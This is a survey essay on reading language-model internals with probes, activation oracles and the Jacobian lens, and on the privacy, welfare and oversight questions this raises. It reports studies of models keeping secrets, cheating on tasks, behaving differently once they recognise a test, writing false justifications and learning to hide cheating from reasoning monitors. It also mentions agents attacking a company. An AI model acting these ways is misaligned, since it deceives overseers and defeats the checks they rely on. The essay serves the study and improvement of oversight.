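A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Karvonen and colleagues built what they call an activation oracle, a second copy of a model that is meant to answer any question about the first copy's activations. They insert those activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing the words before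 or after a passage.

They then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models would give hints about a word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read the models' internals. For models following a concealed instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. These results are impressive because the oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets, but it still got the word wrong about four times in five. It also tends to answer whether or not it has good grounds, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

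An activation oracle's fluency creates a further problem, as it does when a language model turns faint EEG signals into complete sentences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that, which anyone with the transcript could do. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about invented people and then giving them only a name. The oracle correctly stated a fact, such as the person's favourite food, about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts weren't in the text, so the oracle must have got some of them from the activations.

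In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that needs neither labels nor a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out two rescaling steps, the readout is:

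Word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into words. The highest-scoring words describe what the model is ready to talk about, even if it never mentions it. While one model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

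Unlike most work on probes, the paper also tests whether these representations affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do without writing out the steps. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected the test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. This suggests that the words corresponded to something that affected what the model did.

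Reading the list of words still involves reverse inference. To treat "trick" as a sign of a plan to deceive, one would need to know how often the word appears when a model is describing a card trick or checking someone else's code. The lens also mainly captures concepts that fit into a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent replication.

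### When a probe's output would be a mental state

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. He can make good forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says, but these forecasts are not his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that the model itself never uses. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something:

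1. Information: the pattern carries information about the thing.
2. Use: the model uses the pattern to do its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about the thing.

A belief about the user's gender could meet all three. A probe would have to predict the assumed gender from the activations in conversations unlike its training examples. Replacing the pattern for "woman" with the one for "man" should change the French endings and the answers to health questions, but not the model's arithmetic. If the user was a man, the pattern for "woman" should still produce feminine endings, since a mistaken belief guides behaviour as a correct one does. Cooney and colleagues showed part of this through the models' behaviour and written reasoning. If altering the activations also had these effects, we could reasonably call the state a belief in a functional sense. It would still be unclear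 whether the model experiences anything and whether reading the state could wrong the model. The Anthropic paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

Lying is harder to establish because a lie involves both a belief and a statement that contradicts it. A researcher would first have to identify the belief without relying on the lie probe, then show that the probe responds to the contradiction and not to role-play, disobedience or an unlikely choice of words. If the probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, the researcher would also need evidence that the model chose the statement for its effect on the listener, such as the model dropping the false claim once the listener could check it.

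Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie-detection probes is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test probes only on lies that another method has exposed. A probe that passed every such test might still miss lies that no other method can detect, where it would be most useful.

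## Whether limits on mind reading apply to AI models

A probe that reads a language model's activations can reveal information about the user or about the model itself. While a woman plans a holiday with an AI assistant, for example, the activations may carry a guess about her age or education, and anyone who reads the guess learns something about her. This raises ordinary questions of human privacy, whether or not the model has interests of its own. The activations may also indicate whether the model is about to give a false answer. Reading such information can wrong the model only if it has interests, though some limits on doing so may make sense for other reasons.

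### What a model infers about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that shows people what the model seems to have inferred about them. The researchers trained probes on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations rarely come with such labels, so the training conversations used language models playing users with assigned attributes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

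Nineteen people then asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. A panel beside the chat showed the guesses, and one version let people change them. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent), though the group was too small and highly educated to establish the size of the gap among all users.

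Changing the chatbot's estimate of a user's traits could change its answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In a separate test, the chatbot's answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

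*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) weakens part of the evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. It reports a test that predicted the same attributes from the words and short letter sequences in the conversations, without a pretrained language model. The test scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probes, and 0.92 for gender, compared with the probes' 0.94. The role-played users' writing apparently revealed these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't establish that the model had formed a picture of its user, though it doesn't rule that out.

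Chen and colleagues have better evidence from altering the activations. They pushed the activations towards opposite attributes, such as "adolescent" and "older adult", and asked another model, GPT-4, which answer suited which user. GPT-4 matched 93 to 100 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the attribute. A strong enough push might produce an effect that the model doesn't normally show, but this is less likely to explain one error in the user study. The panel labelled a man as female, although he hadn't mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The wrong guess apparently still guided the answers, as Levinstein and Herrmann would expect of a real representation.

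### Who may see the guess

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant to help her answer a harsh email from her manager, and a probe labels her "distressed". If only she sees the label, it may help her understand why the assistant's tone has changed. If the company forwards it to her manager, he learns something she was trying to keep from him. Horiuchi's source-neutral rule would treat showing the label only to her more leniently than using it in a way that affected her job. But the rule covers only mental states, so she would have to rely on general privacy and discrimination law for guesses about her age or gender.

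Rules about the brain and body would do little to help her, because the label comes from her writing, not a sensor. A court would probably treat activations computed from her email like the email itself. Even a law against probing activations might achieve little, since an employer could get similar results by counting words. This supports Horiuchi's case for regulating the inference, whatever data it comes from.

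A brain decoder creates a new inference about someone, while a chatbot may already be using its guess about a user before anyone reads it. Banning the probe that reads the guess would keep it from an employee's manager, but would also stop the employee from finding out why she got a worse answer. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, therefore argue that AI systems should display their inferences about the user, much as a car displays its speed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the neurons behind a model's guess that someone who likes lifting heavy weights is male, and cites the view that showing users such guesses is ethically necessary.

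Most participants in the dashboard study wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them. Five were still uncomfortable that the chatbot was making guesses, and seven worried about privacy, some because companies might use the guesses for advertising. One woman said that if the model's picture of her was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

Viégas and Wattenberg accept that it may be better not to show users some accurate information. A programmer might be insulted by an assistant's estimate of her skill, for example. They suggest showing a guess only if it is true, necessary and kind. That is a good reason to let the programmer hide the estimate, but it doesn't justify showing her employer an estimate that she can't see. Letting users correct guesses also carries a risk. A poor user who marks herself as poor to get cheaper suggestions may find it humiliating,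 and her correction gives the company a reliable label in place of a guess. The company should need her separate permission to use that label for anything else.

### Testing a product or watching someone

Most engineers would say that reading a model's states needs no justification. If models have no moral status, meaning that they don't matter for their own sake, using a probe is a way of testing a product, like X-raying an aircraft wing, and requires no permission from the model. An engineer can hold this view and still accept that models have beliefs in a functional sense, like the assumed gender in Cooney and colleagues' experiment, because a thing might have such beliefs and feel nothing. Some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI, according to MINT Research's *AI Welfare*, but a statute can't settle whether a model has experiences.

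Others think the uncertainty creates duties. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question*, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued in 2024 that some AI systems may come to deserve moral consideration, and that people should therefore treat AI welfare as a real policy issue now. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) asked whether AI safety conflicts with AI welfare. According to MINT Research's summary of the paper, the usual safety methods include confining a model, deceiving it, altering its values and shutting it down, and the paper classes studying a model's internals as surveillance. Doing these things to a person would need a strong justification.

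Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that he rejects the idea that safety and welfare are fundamentally in tension. Reading a model's internals may support both. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Long, writes that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes reports loneliness between conversations. When someone asks Claude what it is like to be itself, neurons associated with pretending to be happy become active. This is weak evidence of hidden unhappiness, since the same neurons might respond to any question about pretending to be happy. But if training has shaped what a model says about itself, its internals may offer one of the few independent checks on those statements. A ban on reading internals could then leave a model with interests worse off, much as Fins fears that strict rules on brain technology could harm conscious patients who can't speak.

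Even if developers need a justification for reading a model's states, they can often give one. Human rights law permits intrusions on privacy that are necessary and proportionate, and an AI agent with access to computer systems can do serious damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Lever's argument about voting also supports reading such an agent's states, because an agent that controls a company's servers holds power over others, which makes it more like a legislator than a voter in this respect.

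If models have interests, training them is harder to justify than reading their internal states. Mendlow's right of mental integrity protects people from having their thoughts forcibly altered, and developers routinely alter their models' dispositions through training. Someone who believes that models may have such a right should therefore worry more about training than about probes.

### Which human reasons need a subject

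Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a program that keeps failing its tests. The agent could repair the program or secretly rewrite the tests. A probe trained to detect an intention to cheat gives a high score before the agent has changed anything, and the developer has to decide what to do.

Exposure harms a person because others can shame or exploit her once they know what she thinks. An agent without interests can't be harmed in this way, but reading its activations may expose the customer whose code it is working on, so the developer still owes the customer confidentiality. The developer has the same duty when outsiders inspect the model. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Goodfire, will analyse its models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms from another assessor, Apollo Research.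 These terms protect the company and its staff by letting OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information and restrict the publication of what its employees say.

Consent also requires someone whose permission counts. The agent's agreement to the probe might not count, because the developer could have trained it to agree. If the agent did have interests, an independent guardian might have to decide for it, as relatives sometimes do for patients who can't consent.

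Duff's argument about the chance to change one's mind rests on respect for someone who can still be reasoned with. Pausing an agent without interests shows it no disrespect. The developer can also save the agent's state and resume the work later, whereas a detained person never gets the lost time back. The developer can even copy the agent into an isolated system and watch whether the copy cheats, but nobody can check a prediction about a person this way. If the agent had interests, though, the copy presumably would too.

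There are two reasons to protect unbidden thoughts. The first is that it is unfair to penalise a person for a thought she didn't choose, which applies to an AI agent only if it can be treated unfairly. The second is that the thought is a poor sign of what she will do, and this is also true of an AI agent. A coding agent may consider rewriting the tests its code must pass and reject the idea, and an agent checking another programmer's work for cheating could hardly avoid representing cheating. A developer who treated every high score for cheating as misconduct would discard some careful agents.

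Being watched also raises two separate concerns. Distress requires a subject that can feel it, but observation can also distort what the observer sees. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study of whether models can control the reasoning they write before answering, for instance by solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Most of them succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the success rate by at most four percentage points. So far, being watched seems to have only a small effect on what models can keep out of their reasoning.

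Limits on state power protect people from governments that would punish dissent. This reason for limits also applies to reading AI models, even if a model has no interests and can't be wronged, because its users still have freedom to lose. A government could order a developer to hand over an assistant's guesses about its users' politics. It could also order the developer to search the model for opinions the government disliked and train them out, which would change the answers that millions of people receive.

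The probe's errors matter whether or not the model is a subject. If the agent has no interests, a false alarm does not wrong it, but still stops useful work and may lead the developer to retrain the agent on a wrong label. A missed case of cheating leaves the customer with a broken program. The developer should therefore validate the probe on the kind of work the agent does.

The action principle therefore loses most of its moral force when the subject is a model without interests. A developer can refuse to release such a model because of what a probe shows, even if it has never misbehaved, without wronging it, whereas an employer who rejected an applicant on similar evidence would wrong her. The principle's remaining support is Morse's claim that conduct is usually the better evidence, which is somewhat doubtful for AI models.

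### When a model recognises a test

Morse could check a defendant's claim to be unintelligent against records of what she did before she was charged. But developers have to judge a new model largely by its behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Working with Apollo Research, OpenAI tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training two models to reason about rules against these actions cut their rate from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations might have confounded the results. The lower rates could mean that the training made the models more honest, or that it made them better at noticing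 when they were being tested.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57 and 53 per cent of attempts respectively. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment for the comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, a developer who tested only with the benchmark statement in the prompt would underestimate cheating on that task almost fivefold.

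Models also sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI checked how often this happened with six of its models. In one test, they expressed this suspicion in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes examined. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

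Reading a model's internals is most useful when the model may recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, the model sometimes behaved maliciously only after researchers had removed the internal signs that it had recognised a test. The unaltered model would have seemed safe in the same tests. Developers would have missed this under an action principle that allowed them to judge models only by their behaviour in tests.

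Developers can still learn a lot from a model's conduct in real use, the closest equivalent to the records in Morse's case. Evidence of a model's reasoning can also mislead. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model monitoring another missed 19 per cent of the records containing a violation, but 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of records compared. Perhaps the written reasoning made the violations sound justified. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't reveal, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. A monitor should probably judge the actions first and then check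 whether the reasoning gives it cause to look again.

OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking models that do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer following this advice could hold back a model that had done nothing wrong, because it recognised tests so often that its good behaviour in them was weak evidence of how it behaves outside them.

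### Why OpenAI hides written reasoning from its graders

OpenAI limits one use of a model's reasoning. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its early guidelines on the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing such training. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, the graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

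This looks like the action principle, since the graders judge what the model does without seeing what it was thinking, but the newspaper says the aim is to keep models from evading the monitors that read their reasoning. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 tasks and admits it in its written reasoning in 15 of them. If graders penalise the admissions, training may teach the model to stop cheating, or only to stop admitting it. In the second case, the model still cheats in 20 tasks, but a monitor that relies on admissions catches none of them. The developer sees admitted cheating fall from 15 tasks to zero and may conclude that the training worked.

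OpenAI's other practices confirm that the rule is there to protect the evidence. The company still reads its models' reasoning, which a rule made for the models' sake would presumably have restricted too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. When OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of some released models during training, it investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and found no clear sign that it had. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

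Unlike a right, a rule with this purpose can become unnecessary. OpenAI would lose its reason for the restriction if researchers found a way to grade reasoning without teaching models to conceal things. Mendlow's objection to punishing thoughts, however, would still stand even if everyone's thoughts were known for certain.

The written reasoning is already incomplete. In a 2025 study that Exame describes, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Leaving out a hint isn't always deceptive, because a hint can influence the written steps without being named. But when the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

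In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since it makes hiding things in that reasoning harder. The Decoder reported that reinforcement learning had reduced this control more than tenfold in that study. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, and that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write.

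Developers would then have to rely more on actions and activations, and the same problem could arise with probes. If training rewarded a model for a low deception score, the model might learn to lie in a way the probe doesn't detect. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping at least one probe out of training and using it only to check the finished model.
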